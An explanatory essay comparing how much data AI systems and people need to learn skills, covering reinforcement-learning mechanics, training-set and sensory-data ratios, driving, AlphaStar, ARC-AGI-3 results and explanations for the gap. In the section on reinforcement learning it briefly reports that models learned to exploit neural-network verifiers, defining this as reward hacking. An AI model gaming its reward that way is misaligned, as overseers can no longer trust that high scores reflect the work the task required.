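# Sample efficiency of AI systems, and how generated practice tasks and continuing reinforcement learning can make up for it

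## What sample efficiency means

Sample efficiency measures how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Machine learning researchers have long used the term to compare algorithms, but lately it usually refers to a difference between AI systems and people. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents, trains on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and it often needs a great many new examples to pick up a skill that a person would learn from a few. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) offers sample efficiency as one definition of intelligence. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) defines weak sample efficiency in an AI system as needing much more data than a human to learn a new skill.

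Sample efficiency matters most where data is scarce. A system that needs thousands of examples will be slow to master a task that has only ten, unless it can make up the shortfall. The main candidate for doing this is to use computation to generate practice tasks and learn from them. Whether such a system counts as sample-efficient depends on whether the definition counts only real examples or also the ones the system generates.

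The data that matter for the definition are external data, meaning examples, feedback or interactions that come from the world, as opposed to what a system makes for itself. Let s(n) be the learner's skill after n units of external data, and let L be the level of skill someone wants. Then

N(L) = the smallest n for which s(n) is at least L

and a learner with a low N(L) is sample-efficient. The number means nothing until someone states the level required, what the learner already knew, and what counts as one unit.

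A learner's sample efficiency depends on the score it is required to reach. Suppose one learner scores 60% after 5 examples but never gets past 70%, while another needs 50 examples to score 60% but goes on to reach 95%. The first learner is ten times as sample-efficient if the required score is 60%, but has no sample efficiency figure at 90% because it never reaches that score. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, describes the same approach for spending, which is to fix a target score and ask how much money, time or text a system needs to reach it. That amount is finite only if the system can reach the score at all. METR also describes a similar crossover, in which AI agents beat people at low spending and people beat agents at high spending.

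Prior knowledge is the bigger source of confusion. A nurse can learn to use a new infusion pump from one demonstration, but someone with no medical training would need more. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill, relative to its priors (what it starts with) and its experience. Chollet argued that if we don't control for these, a developer can reach high skill at any number of tasks by supplying unlimited priors or experience, and end up with a system that barely generalises. We can therefore ask at least two questions about any learner, and the answers can differ enormously: how much data has it needed since it began, and how much more does it need for the next skill?

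Choosing what to count as a sample is hard because language models learn in more than one way, and a different unit seems natural for each.

### How a language model learns

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts each next token in a huge body of text. A token is a word or a fragment of one. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The token is the natural unit for counting samples, but it is a rough one. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that two datasets with the same number of tokens can differ a great deal in redundancy, quality and relevance to the task. Developers often follow pretraining with supervised fine-tuning, which applies the same procedure to a smaller set of demonstrations.

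Reinforcement learning (RL) also changes the weights, but the model learns from its own attempts. One complete attempt at a task is called a rollout. A verifier, which may be a program, another model or a person, checks whether the rollout succeeded, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1, an early and influential reasoning model, using simple rules as the verifier on maths and code (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). A program compared the model's final answer with the known one, or ran its code against test cases. The company avoided using a neural network as the verifier on these tasks because it had seen models learn to exploit such verifiers in long training runs. Scoring well with the verifier without doing what the task was meant to require is called reward hacking.

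A model learns in context when it adapts its behaviour to examples, instructions or the results of its own actions within a session, without changing its weights. The adaptation is lost when the session ends, unless someone has saved it as text for the next session.

These ways of learning get very different amounts of information from a sample. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of RL on small budgets, notes that every token of a demonstration teaches the model something. In RL, the model has to write an entire attempt before it gets a single score.

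### One step of reinforcement learning

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, is a popular RL algorithm for language models. It remains common for training on maths and code, according to *Demystifying OPD* (2026). A score means little without an estimate of how well the model was likely to do on the question, because success on a very hard question matters much more than success on an easy one. Earlier methods trained a second network, about as large as the model itself, to make that estimate. GRPO instead has the model attempt the same question several times and compares each attempt's score with the scores of the others.

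Verma's worked example has four rollouts of one maths question.

1. The model writes four complete answers, and the program records how probable the model considered each token.
2. The verifier scores them 1, 0, 0 and 1.
3. The program computes an advantage for each rollout: its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Here the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5, so the correct answers get +1 and the wrong ones get −1.
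4. The weights shift so that every token in the correct answers becomes a little more probable and every token in the wrong ones a little less. A cap, typically around 20% in either direction, limits how far one step can push any token's probability.

The updated model then makes the next batch of attempts. The model has to keep producing new attempts because each update is calculated as if they came from roughly the current model, so old ones quickly become less useful for training.

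The last step is crude because all the tokens in a rollout share one advantage. If a wrong answer has nine good lines and one bad one, training penalizes all ten, and it takes many rollouts for such errors to average out. If all four answers had scored the same, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing. The signal is strongest when the model succeeds about half the time, according to *Prompt replay* (2026). Verma's first run stayed at a score of zero for 156 steps because the model could not yet do the task.

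### What counts as a sample

The number of samples in a training run can vary widely depending on what is counted. In training DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version that learned by RL alone, DeepSeek-AI used 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts. The run went through its question set 1.6 times, so the set must have held roughly 208,000 questions. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a math competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

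In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on a single maths problem, with 1,024 attempts at it per step. Its score on MATH500, a standard set of 500 problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, as high as when they trained it on 1,209 problems. The run used about 200,000 times fewer problems than DeepSeek's, but more than a third as many rollouts (around 2 million over 2,000 steps). The models and targets were different, so neither ratio is evidence of which method is better. But the gap between the two ratios is a reason to be cautious about a bare claim like "learned from one example".

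A model's prior knowledge also affects its measured sample efficiency. One of the problems that worked as the sole training example concerned wind pressure on a sail, and before any training the model could usually do all of it except the final cube root. Wang and colleagues found that part of the gain came from the model learning to put its answers in the expected format. Rewarding varied output, regardless of whether the answers were right, added 27.4 points on MATH500 by itself. *Prompt replay* warns that the Qwen2.5-Math models improve too easily under RL to be a reliable guide to other models, although Wang and colleagues also saw substantial gains on a Llama model. Most likely, the one problem brought out ability that the model already had from pretraining. N(L) was tiny because s(0), the score before training, understated that ability.

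Patel contrasts a student, who might practise a textbook problem once or twice, with GRPO, which he says runs hundreds to thousands of rollouts per task. The published settings for DeepSeek-R1-Zero work out to about 26 rollouts per question, and Shao and colleagues sampled 64 each time a question came up. The student still makes far fewer attempts than that, but the gap is smaller than Patel suggests.

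Suppose a company wants an AI system to diagnose faults in a rare model of lift from its maintenance logs, and has 10 real logs whose faults are known. The system writes 10,000 practice logs modelled on them, each with a fault it chose in advance, and makes 16 rollouts on each. A program checks every diagnosis against the chosen fault. After training, the system diagnoses 90% of new real logs correctly. An apprentice engineer reaches the same accuracy after studying 40 real logs twice each.

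| What one counts | AI system | Apprentice | Who looks more sample-efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real logs | 10 | 40 | The system, by a factor of 4 |
| Distinct logs practised on | 10,000 | 40 | The apprentice, by a factor of 250 |
| Attempts | 160,000 | 80 | The apprentice, by a factor of 2,000 |

By the definition given above, only the top row of the table matters, and it shows that the system is more sample efficient than the apprentice. This is only because its diagnoses could be checked without feedback from the world. If a human engineer had needed to judge all 160,000 diagnoses, those judgements would have counted as external data, raising the system's total from 10 to 160,010. Game-playing agents that train in simulation raise the same question of what to count. The table also leaves out what each learner knew at the start. The system could write plausible lift logs only because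 it had read about lifts in pretraining, and the apprentice presumably had some schooling.

### What sample efficiency is not

Compute efficiency is how little computation a learner needs to reach a given level of performance, and improving sample efficiency can reduce it. The lift system kept its external count at 10 by using computation to run 160,000 rollouts. Pretraining involves the same trade-off. According to *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026), developers with plenty of text do best to enlarge the model and the dataset in proportion, while those with a fixed stock of text have to put extra computation into repeating it or into a bigger model. A developer with plenty of text has little reason to make its model learn more from each page, so the amount of data the model uses is partly an economic choice.

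A system's sample efficiency includes both how well it learns in context and how much it gains when its weights change. In-context learning can be very sample-efficient. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka et al., 2026) shows how much a system can gain without changing any weights. Language models experimented on simulated physics puzzles, and after each round a model added notes on what had worked and what had gone wrong to a "skill bank" that it could consult later. On the two hardest kinds of puzzle, where the models had almost never succeeded unaided, Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate on new instances rose to 83% and 96%.

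That skill bank persists across sessions, which brings the method close to continual learning. In continual learning, a model improves from experience after release without losing earlier skills, through either saved notes or weight updates. Sample efficiency does not guarantee this, because a model might learn a new task from ten examples but get worse at three old ones.

Generalisation is harder to separate from sample efficiency. Forethought defines it separately, as how well learning transfers to new situations, but uses "sample efficiency" for both on the grounds that weakness in either causes poor performance where data is scarce. That seems fine for forecasting, but it loses a distinction that is useful for measurement, since a system could learn to read one manufacturer's logs from ten examples and still fail on another's.

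### Learning from zero samples

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like learning algorithms, thinks talk of sample efficiency is often misleading. He points out that people often do things nobody has done before. In such cases there are zero samples, so it is unclear what sample efficiency could mean.

Ryan Greenblatt, who also works on AI safety, replied that one can still loosely compare an AI system with a person wherever some learning takes place, including on the job, by giving both the same data and seeing how much each gets out of it. He granted that the comparison is meaningless for tasks in which people do not rely on learning, and that the boundary between learning and other kinds of thinking is fuzzy.

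Greenblatt's reply seems partly right. Someone who can do a new thing immediately has an N(L) of zero, and succeeds because of what they already knew and how well they reasoned from it. AI systems have done this too. METR cites an OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry in 2026. But most unprecedented work involves a lot of learning. The founder of a new kind of restaurant has no earlier one to copy, but still learns what to change from the first month's empty tables and returned plates. Each of those is an external sample, and it makes sense to ask how many a person or an AI system would need.

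## How large the gap between AI systems and people is

The most commonly quoted ratios compare everything a model has trained on with everything a person has heard or read, and they run from about 50,000 to a million. Ratios of the new data each needs to learn one more skill vary much more. In driving the ratio can reach the millions, but in unfamiliar puzzle games the best AI systems now need less experience than a typical successful human player.

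### Language

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. With 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, that comes to

2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words

which Patel rounds to 200 million and treats as the same number of tokens. He sets this against tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens for the leading models, and calls the difference close to a million-fold. A million-fold difference would need a training set of 200 trillion tokens. At 10 trillion, the ratio is 50,000.

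According to their developers, the open models DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 were each trained on about 15 trillion tokens, Qwen 3 on 36 trillion and Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion. These figures are 75,000 to 200,000 times Patel's figure for an adult. An English word takes about 1.3 tokens on average, so converting tokens to words would lower the ratios by about a quarter.

The number of words a child encounters is uncertain too. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on a child-sized amount of text, assumes that a child has encountered about 100 million words by age 13, or 7.7 million a year. Patel's rate gives 11.7 million a year. Gilkerson and colleagues estimated in 2017 that children under four hear only a few million words a year from adults, which would add up to tens of millions by age 12. With the BabyLM figure, the published training sets are 150,000 to 400,000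 times larger than the child's. The ratio stays fairly close to 100,000 under all of these estimates.

The bigger problem is that the model and the person end up knowing different things. A leading model can write in dozens of languages and answer questions on tax law and organic chemistry, which no 18-year-old can. Language models are also better than people at predicting the next token, the task they train on, and already were in 2022. In the notation of the previous section, the model's L is higher than the person's on most of what its training covers, so some of the extra data goes toward extra skill, though we don't know how much.

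BabyLM avoids part of this problem by holding the training data fixed and measuring what a model can learn from it. In the first round, in 2023, the winning models trained on no more than 100 million words, yet they scored higher on tests of grammar and sentence understanding than some models trained on trillions. Ordering the text from easy to hard helped little. In the 2024 round, the best entry was good at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones but only modestly better than chance on a test of basic facts about the world. Entries in that round that used more computation tended to score higher. So the number of words a child encounters seems to be enough for a model to learn most of English grammar, but not what a 13-year-old knows.

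### The senses

A child learns from its senses as well as from words. It hears "dog" while looking at a dog and perhaps touching it. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argued in 2024 that a four-year-old has taken in more data through its eyes than a language model gets from text. He estimated that 2 million optic nerve fibres, each carrying 10 bytes per second, deliver 1.15 petabytes over 16,000 waking hours. A training set of 10 trillion tokens at 2 bytes each is 20 terabytes, so the child has taken in about 57 times as much.

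LeCun's assumed rate of 10 bytes, or 80 bits, per fibre per second looks too high. Koch and colleagues measured signals from guinea pig retinas in 2006 and estimated that a human retina sends about 10 million bits per second through about a million fibres, or 10 bits per fibre per second. The two eyes also see much of the same scene, so the second eye adds perhaps 20% rather than 100%. The table applies both sets of figures to a child's first 12 years.

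| | LeCun's figures | Corrected figures |
|---|---|---|
| Rate per fibre | 80 bits per second | 10 bits per second |
| Effective number of fibres | 2 million | 1.2 million |
| Total rate | 160 million bits per second | 12 million bits per second |
| Waking time to age 12 | 200 million seconds | 200 million seconds |
| Total | 4 petabytes | 300 terabytes |

A 40-trillion-token training set takes up 80 terabytes, so the child has received about 4 times as much data on the corrected figures and 50 times as much on LeCun's. Compressing the text to its information content, roughly 4 bits per token, reduces it to 20 terabytes and raises the corrected ratio to 15. But then we should also compress the visual stream, and an hour spent looking at the same kitchen would compress a great deal. Patel counts all of a person's sensory input up to adulthood as only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens.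 At 100 billion, the model has received 400 times as much data as the person. The choice of how to compress visual input can therefore change the ratio by a factor of more than 1,000 and reverse which of the two has received more data.

There is also good reason to doubt that this data matters much for general intelligence. Patel and Steven Byrnes both point out that people blind from birth are about as intelligent as everyone else, and both make the same point about people with more severe sensory loss. Byrnes thinks vision makes up more than 99% of sensory input, though he says how to calculate this is controversial. If he is right, a blind 12-year-old has received at most about 3 terabytes, less than a twentieth of the 80-terabyte text set. If the other senses together carry as much data as sight, which is also plausible, the blind child has still received much more data than the model.

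The argument shows that people can do without sight. It is weaker evidence that they could do without any sensory experience, because a blind child still handles objects, moves around and hears people talk about what they are doing. Deafblind people are a harder test, but many had some sight or hearing when they were young. Patel adds that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million words. He cites no study for this, and a child in a signing household may see signed conversation all day.

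### Driving, robots and office work

A teenager learns to drive with 20 to 30 hours of practice, or 600 to 900 miles at an average of 30 miles per hour. By mid-2026 Waymo's cars had driven about 200 million miles without a driver, and Tesla's customers had driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving system. That is at least 220,000 times the teenager's distance for Waymo and up to 17 million times for Tesla.

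Patel says Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as the teenager, even counting the teenager's 16 years of learning how objects move, which critics usually say the comparison leaves out. Sixteen years at 16 waking hours a day is about 93,000 hours. At 30 miles per hour, Tesla's 10 billion miles take about 330 million hours, or 3,600 times as many, which is within Patel's range. Waymo's 200 million miles take only 6.7 million hours, or 70 times as many, which is well below it.

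Even these ratios probably overstate how much driving data the systems need. Fleet mileage measures how far the cars have driven, not N(L), and much of that driving came after they could already drive well. It also doesn't show how many of those miles the companies trained on. The required levels differ too, since a company running cars with nobody at the wheel needs them to be much safer than a 17-year-old who has just passed a driving test. However, Waymo also trains its system on billions of simulated miles, which the ratio leaves out because they are not external data.

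Byrnes accepts that comparing 30 hours of lessons with a fleet's mileage is unfair, but thinks a fair comparison would still favour the brain. He argues that no existing general learning algorithm would drive like a person after the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with books and videos, and then 30 hours in a real car. If one could, he reasons, somebody would have taken that route instead of the much harder one that Waymo and Tesla took. This seems to me the best argument that the driving gap is real, but it doesn't show how large the gap is. It also holds only if the companies could have afforded to run such a learner and it would have fitted on a car's computer.

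According to Patel, a person can learn to control an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours, whereas millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough for AI systems to do complex, open-ended tasks with the same hardware. This suggests that the hardware is not what limits them. However, the person has already had a lifetime of practice with their own arms.

For office work, Patel describes companies hiring specialists just to turn old documents into polished Word files, so that models can learn from the results. He says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write example answers and marking schemes. The comparison between a trained model and an educated person matters most for learning the next skill, because both have already learned a lot, but it has the least data. Patel doesn't say how many examples each skill takes, and a company may buy thousands because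 they are worth the money, even if the model could have learned from fewer.

### StarCraft II

AlphaStar, a system that DeepMind built in 2019 to play the strategy game StarCraft II, is an older example with better records. It first learned to imitate 971,000 human games. At about 10 minutes each, they add up to 18.5 years of play. Then versions of the system played one another for 44 days. DeepMind's description implies 12 learners, each receiving about 25,000 new steps of play per second, with about 0.369 seconds of game time per step:

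12 × 25,000 × 0.369 × 44 × 86,400 ≈ 420 billion seconds ≈ 13,300 years

AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league of human players. Suppose a talented person needs 8,760 hours to do the same, which is four hours a day for six years, or one year of continuous play. On that assumption, AlphaStar used 18 times as much experience as the person if we count only the human games, and about 13,300 times as much if we count the self-play.

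Whether to count AlphaStar's self-play depends on the purpose. The self-play took computation but no further help from people, so a company deciding whether it has enough human data should ignore it. Someone asking whether AlphaStar learned as quickly as a person should count it, since a human player also learns by playing the game. The 13,300 years are the total for a league of agents, including some that served as practice opponents, so no single agent played that much.

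### Learning an unfamiliar game

These comparisons all concern training, and in-context learning looks very different. The clearest recent test of it is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small games that the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit co-founded by François Chollet, released in March 2026. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but isn't told the rules or the goal. According to the foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go" so that players had to rely on basic ideas like objects and gravity.

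The score depends on how many actions a player takes to finish each level on first meeting the game. If the human baseline is h actions and the system takes a, it earns

(h/a)²

for that level, with a cap on the credit for beating the baseline. Twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%, and ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels carry more weight. Reasoning and running code are free, because only actions that affect the game count. This makes the test close to a direct measurement of N(L), with each of the game's responses as one unit of external data and no charge for computation.

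The best model at launch scored 0.5%. The models finished almost none of the levels. Squaring alone cannot explain so low a score, because testers stop a run at five times the human median, and a level completed at that limit still earns about 4%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from May, reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In the replays, the models dropped correct hypotheses or stuck to wrong ones. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.78%.

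Scores jumped in September, when ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard test set-up and 99.9% in a second one. In the second set-up, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that by December, Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard set-up with 81.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% in the second.

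The two set-ups use different harnesses, the software that passes observations to a model and stores its notes. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The other also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses older material when the session gets long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the effect of these features on GPT-5.6, so part of the early gap came from models losing their earlier reasoning. Astra scores much lower without the second harness, and *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes its near-perfect result to that software. But the second set-up is probably the fairer comparison with a person, because people also remember what they were thinking a move ago, and that memory gives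 them no hint about the game. Even 62.7% is over 100 times the best score in March.

Harnesses that people design around particular games can raise scores greatly on some games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes one that raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, left the weights unchanged and had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and plan with it. However, they used the easier public games, and when the first model scored below 80 on a game, they ran a second model and kept the better score.

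Smaller systems have also improved. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 75.56% with an open model running offline on a single graphics processor for nine hours. The agents kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts, and no weights were trained on the test games.

#### How good the human baseline is

ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two people finished each one. People completed the public games in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, according to totals from the table in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so people who got stuck don't affect it.

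A commenter, momom2, made this complaint among others, calling the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers had chosen a measure to produce a striking result. The criticism is fair for the human score, but it does less to explain the AI scores, which were close to zero because models rarely finished levels. The same flaw makes the later results more impressive, since Astra beat the median of the successful players, who presumably did better than the average person.

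ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark of static puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples, has similar problems. According to Faisal, the best competition score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* questions how much confidence the foundation should have taken from puzzles that only two out of nine people solved. Participants had 90 minutes and earned $5 per solution, so they had a financial reason to skip hard puzzles. The ARC-AGI-3 sessions used a similar scheme, though the foundation removed the sessions of people who rushed through with little effort.

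#### What the result leaves out

Prior practice is harder to control for. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that a developer can generate huge numbers of similar tasks and train on them, and its designers believe this happened with the two earlier benchmarks, intentionally or not. As evidence, they note that Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's own numbering of colours without being told it. The private ARC-AGI-3 games are deliberately different from the public ones, which makes such practice less useful. Still, a score measures how few actions a model needed in a new game without accounting for how many other games it had practised on.

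The games are also simple compared with most work. As ARC Prize acknowledges, they have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Astra used few actions, but its 99.9% run cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while the human testers cost about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

Within those limits, the gap closed in about six months. In June 2026, Patel doubted that the sample efficiency of training had improved much in recent years. Both can be true, because a model may need trillions of tokens of training before it can learn a new game in fewer moves than a person. It is still unclear how far this fast learning extends to skills that take a person months to learn, where the lessons may not fit in a single session.

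### The comparisons side by side

A ratio above 1 means that the AI system used more data than the person.

| Comparison | AI data ÷ human data | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Published training sets against 200 million words by adulthood | 75,000 to 200,000 | The model learns much more than any one person knows |
| The same training sets against 100 million words by age 13 | 150,000 to 400,000 | The same, and the child also learns from its senses |
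| 40 trillion tokens of text against what a child sees by age 12 | 0.02 (LeCun's figures) to 0.27 (corrected) | Raw bits count repetition, and blind people do well without sight |
| Fleet mileage against 20 to 30 hours of driving practice | 220,000 to 17 million | Miles driven are not miles needed, and the teenager has 16 years of earlier experience |
| Fleet hours against 16 years of waking life | 70 to 3,600 | Most of those 16 years have little to do with driving |
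| AlphaStar against 8,760 hours of StarCraft II | 18 (human games) or 13,300 (self-play) | The human figure is an assumption, and the self-play covers many agents |
| GPT-6 Astra's actions in ARC-AGI-3 against the human baseline | About 0.5 | The games are small and predictable, and earlier practice is unknown |

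## Why AI systems may need more data than people

Leading models train on roughly 100,000 times as many words as a person ever encounters, yet the best of them can learn a small unfamiliar game in fewer moves than a person. A good explanation of the data gap has to be consistent with both facts. Researchers have proposed several explanations, most of which could be true together. They differ mainly in how much of the gap they could account for and what closing it would require.

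### Prior knowledge

People rarely learn anything from scratch. A 17-year-old learning to drive already knows how objects move and what a pedestrian is likely to do, while a network with random initial weights has to learn all of this as well as how to drive. If prior knowledge makes learning faster, this difference would explain much of why AI systems need more data than people.

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people depend on such knowledge by taking it away. They built a platform game in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door without touching spikes or enemies, and told players nothing about the goal. They changed how the game looked, and in one version how its ladders worked, so that familiar knowledge no longer helped. A different group of 120 people played each version.

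| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks replace the pictures of objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background textures hide the platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Pictures mislead (spikes look like ice cream) | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As with the background textures, and no two platforms look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
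| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All visual cues about objects masked | 20 | 40 |

When plain blocks replaced the pictures, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key before the door, compared with nearly everyone in the original game. With all the cues masked, players wandered almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many gave up that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25.

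Dubey and colleagues also compared people with an RL agent on a smaller game. People finished it in about 3,000 actions, or 6,500 when new textures hid the cues. The agent took about 4 million actions either way, which is 1,300 times as many as people needed with the cues and 600 times as many as they needed without them. Masking every cue in the larger game slowed people about 11-fold. If it did the same in the smaller one, the agent would still need about 120 times as many actions as people. Even then, the players would know that things fall and that the left key moves a character left. So prior knowledge makes people at least ten times faster in this kind of game, but we can't tell from this experiment whether it explains the rest of the gap between people and the agent.

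Networks benefit from a head start too. In 2026, Lee and colleagues trained a language model on changing grid patterns, each produced by a hidden rule, before giving it any text. Although the patterns contained no words, the model then learned from text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as one without this earlier training.

However, a pretrained model is no longer a beginner, and Patel objects that it still needs a great deal of data for each further skill, while an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn a new programming language. This objection is strong for training that changes the weights but much weaker for in-context learning, since a model can often use an unfamiliar software library after reading the documentation once. Prior knowledge therefore explains why untrained networks do so badly and why trained ones adapt so quickly within a session, but not why training a new skill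 into the weights takes so many examples.

People also choose what to learn next, which in theory could save a lot of data. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the writer Gwern doubts that this explains much, because children will watch the same video hundreds of times and explore a new game largely at random. That is a fair point about small children, but adults choose much better when they look up the exact step that confused them.

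### Evolution

Evolution shaped the newborn brain over hundreds of millions of years. On one view, this was the human equivalent of pretraining, so a fair comparison with AI systems would count our ancestors' experience as well as our own.

The size of the genome limits how far this can go. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, and each is one of four chemical letters, which takes 2 bits to record, so the total is 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Patel uses 3 gigabytes, which allows a byte per pair, but his conclusion holds with either figure. He puts the leading models at about 5 trillion parameters (another name for weights), which take up 10 terabytes at 2 bytes each, or about 13,000 times as much as the genome. The brain has around 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons, so the genome has about one bit for every 17,000 synapses, and much of it has nothing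 to do with the brain.

This rules out a genome that stores the strength of each connection separately, but short genetic instructions could still build useful circuits. Some prey animals can run within hours of birth. But evolution can't have prepared people for everything they now learn. Byrnes notes that people with the same brain design went on to invent farming, science and rockets, which have little to do with life on the savannah.

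A genome can easily hold a learning rule, and a good rule can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, takes only a few hundred lines of code. Byrnes (2026) says in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that replacing an older design with the Transformer made a huge difference, and that the advantage grew as models got larger.

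The brain's learning rule may not be better than the one AI systems use, though. Neural networks learn by backpropagation, which traces each error back through the network to work out how every weight should change. The brain almost certainly learns some other way, but Gwern points out that the brain-like rules researchers have proposed perform no better than backpropagation and often worse. This is only weak evidence that the brain's rule is no better, because nobody knows whether the brain uses any of the proposed rules.

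Evolution may also have found good goals for learning. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist, argued on Patel's podcast that this was its more important discovery. Hunger, pain, curiosity and the wish for approval direct a child's attention to things worth learning. Similar rewards help machines. Agent57, an RL agent with a built-in reward for novelty, beat the standard human score on every game in a set of 57 Atari games, including *Montezuma's Revenge*, where earlier agents had failed because points are so rare. Curiosity is fairly easy to code, but other human drives may be much harder to copy. Byrnes, who has written a lot about reward functions, doubts that they account for most of the gap.

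### Model size

Larger models learn more from each token. If we count each synapse as one parameter, the brain has 100 trillion parameters, 20 times as many as Patel's 5-trillion-parameter model. People may need less data simply because their brains are bigger.

We can test this with a formula from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, often called the Chinchilla law after the model they trained:

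L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. L and N had different meanings in the first section. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and A, B, a and b are constants that the researchers estimated from over 400 training runs. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from having finite data.

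A developer that has divided its computation optimally between parameters and data might ask how much less data it would need with an infinitely large model.

1. Training takes about 6ND operations. For a fixed amount of computation, the loss is lowest when aA/N^a = bB/D^b. The parameter penalty is then b/a times the data penalty.
2. An infinite model has no parameter penalty. The developer can therefore let the data penalty grow to (1 + b/a) times its old size and still end up with the same loss.
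3. The data penalty is proportional to 1/D^b, so the amount of data falls by a factor of (1 + b/a)^(1/b).

With the published values of a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, this factor is 1.82^3.57, or about 8.5. Patel, who makes the same argument, rounds it to 10.

The published constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data for 240 runs from the colours of the points in a graph, and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected values, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658, reduce the factor to 7.1. The same algebra gives the savings for larger but finite models.

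| Increase in parameters | Data saving, published constants | Data saving, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.7 times | 3.5 times |
| 100 times | 6.0 times | 5.3 times |
| Infinite | 8.5 times | 7.1 times |

A developer that trains on 15 trillion tokens would therefore need only about 2.1 trillion if its model were infinitely large. That is still about 10,000 times the 200 million words Patel assumes a person takes in. He concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve.

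The calculation rests on several assumptions, including that the formula holds far beyond the models used to derive it, the largest of which had just over 16 billion parameters. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula predicts larger runs poorly, and that the errors grow with the difference in computation. However, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the main results hold under three ways of counting parameters.

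The formula also works worst for very large models with very little data, and the brain is in a similar situation, since a person encounters about two words for every million synapses. Besiroglu and colleagues left five runs out of their main fit because their losses were unusually high. All five had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter and did worse than the formula predicts, so these runs show no sign that size alone makes a model sample-efficient.

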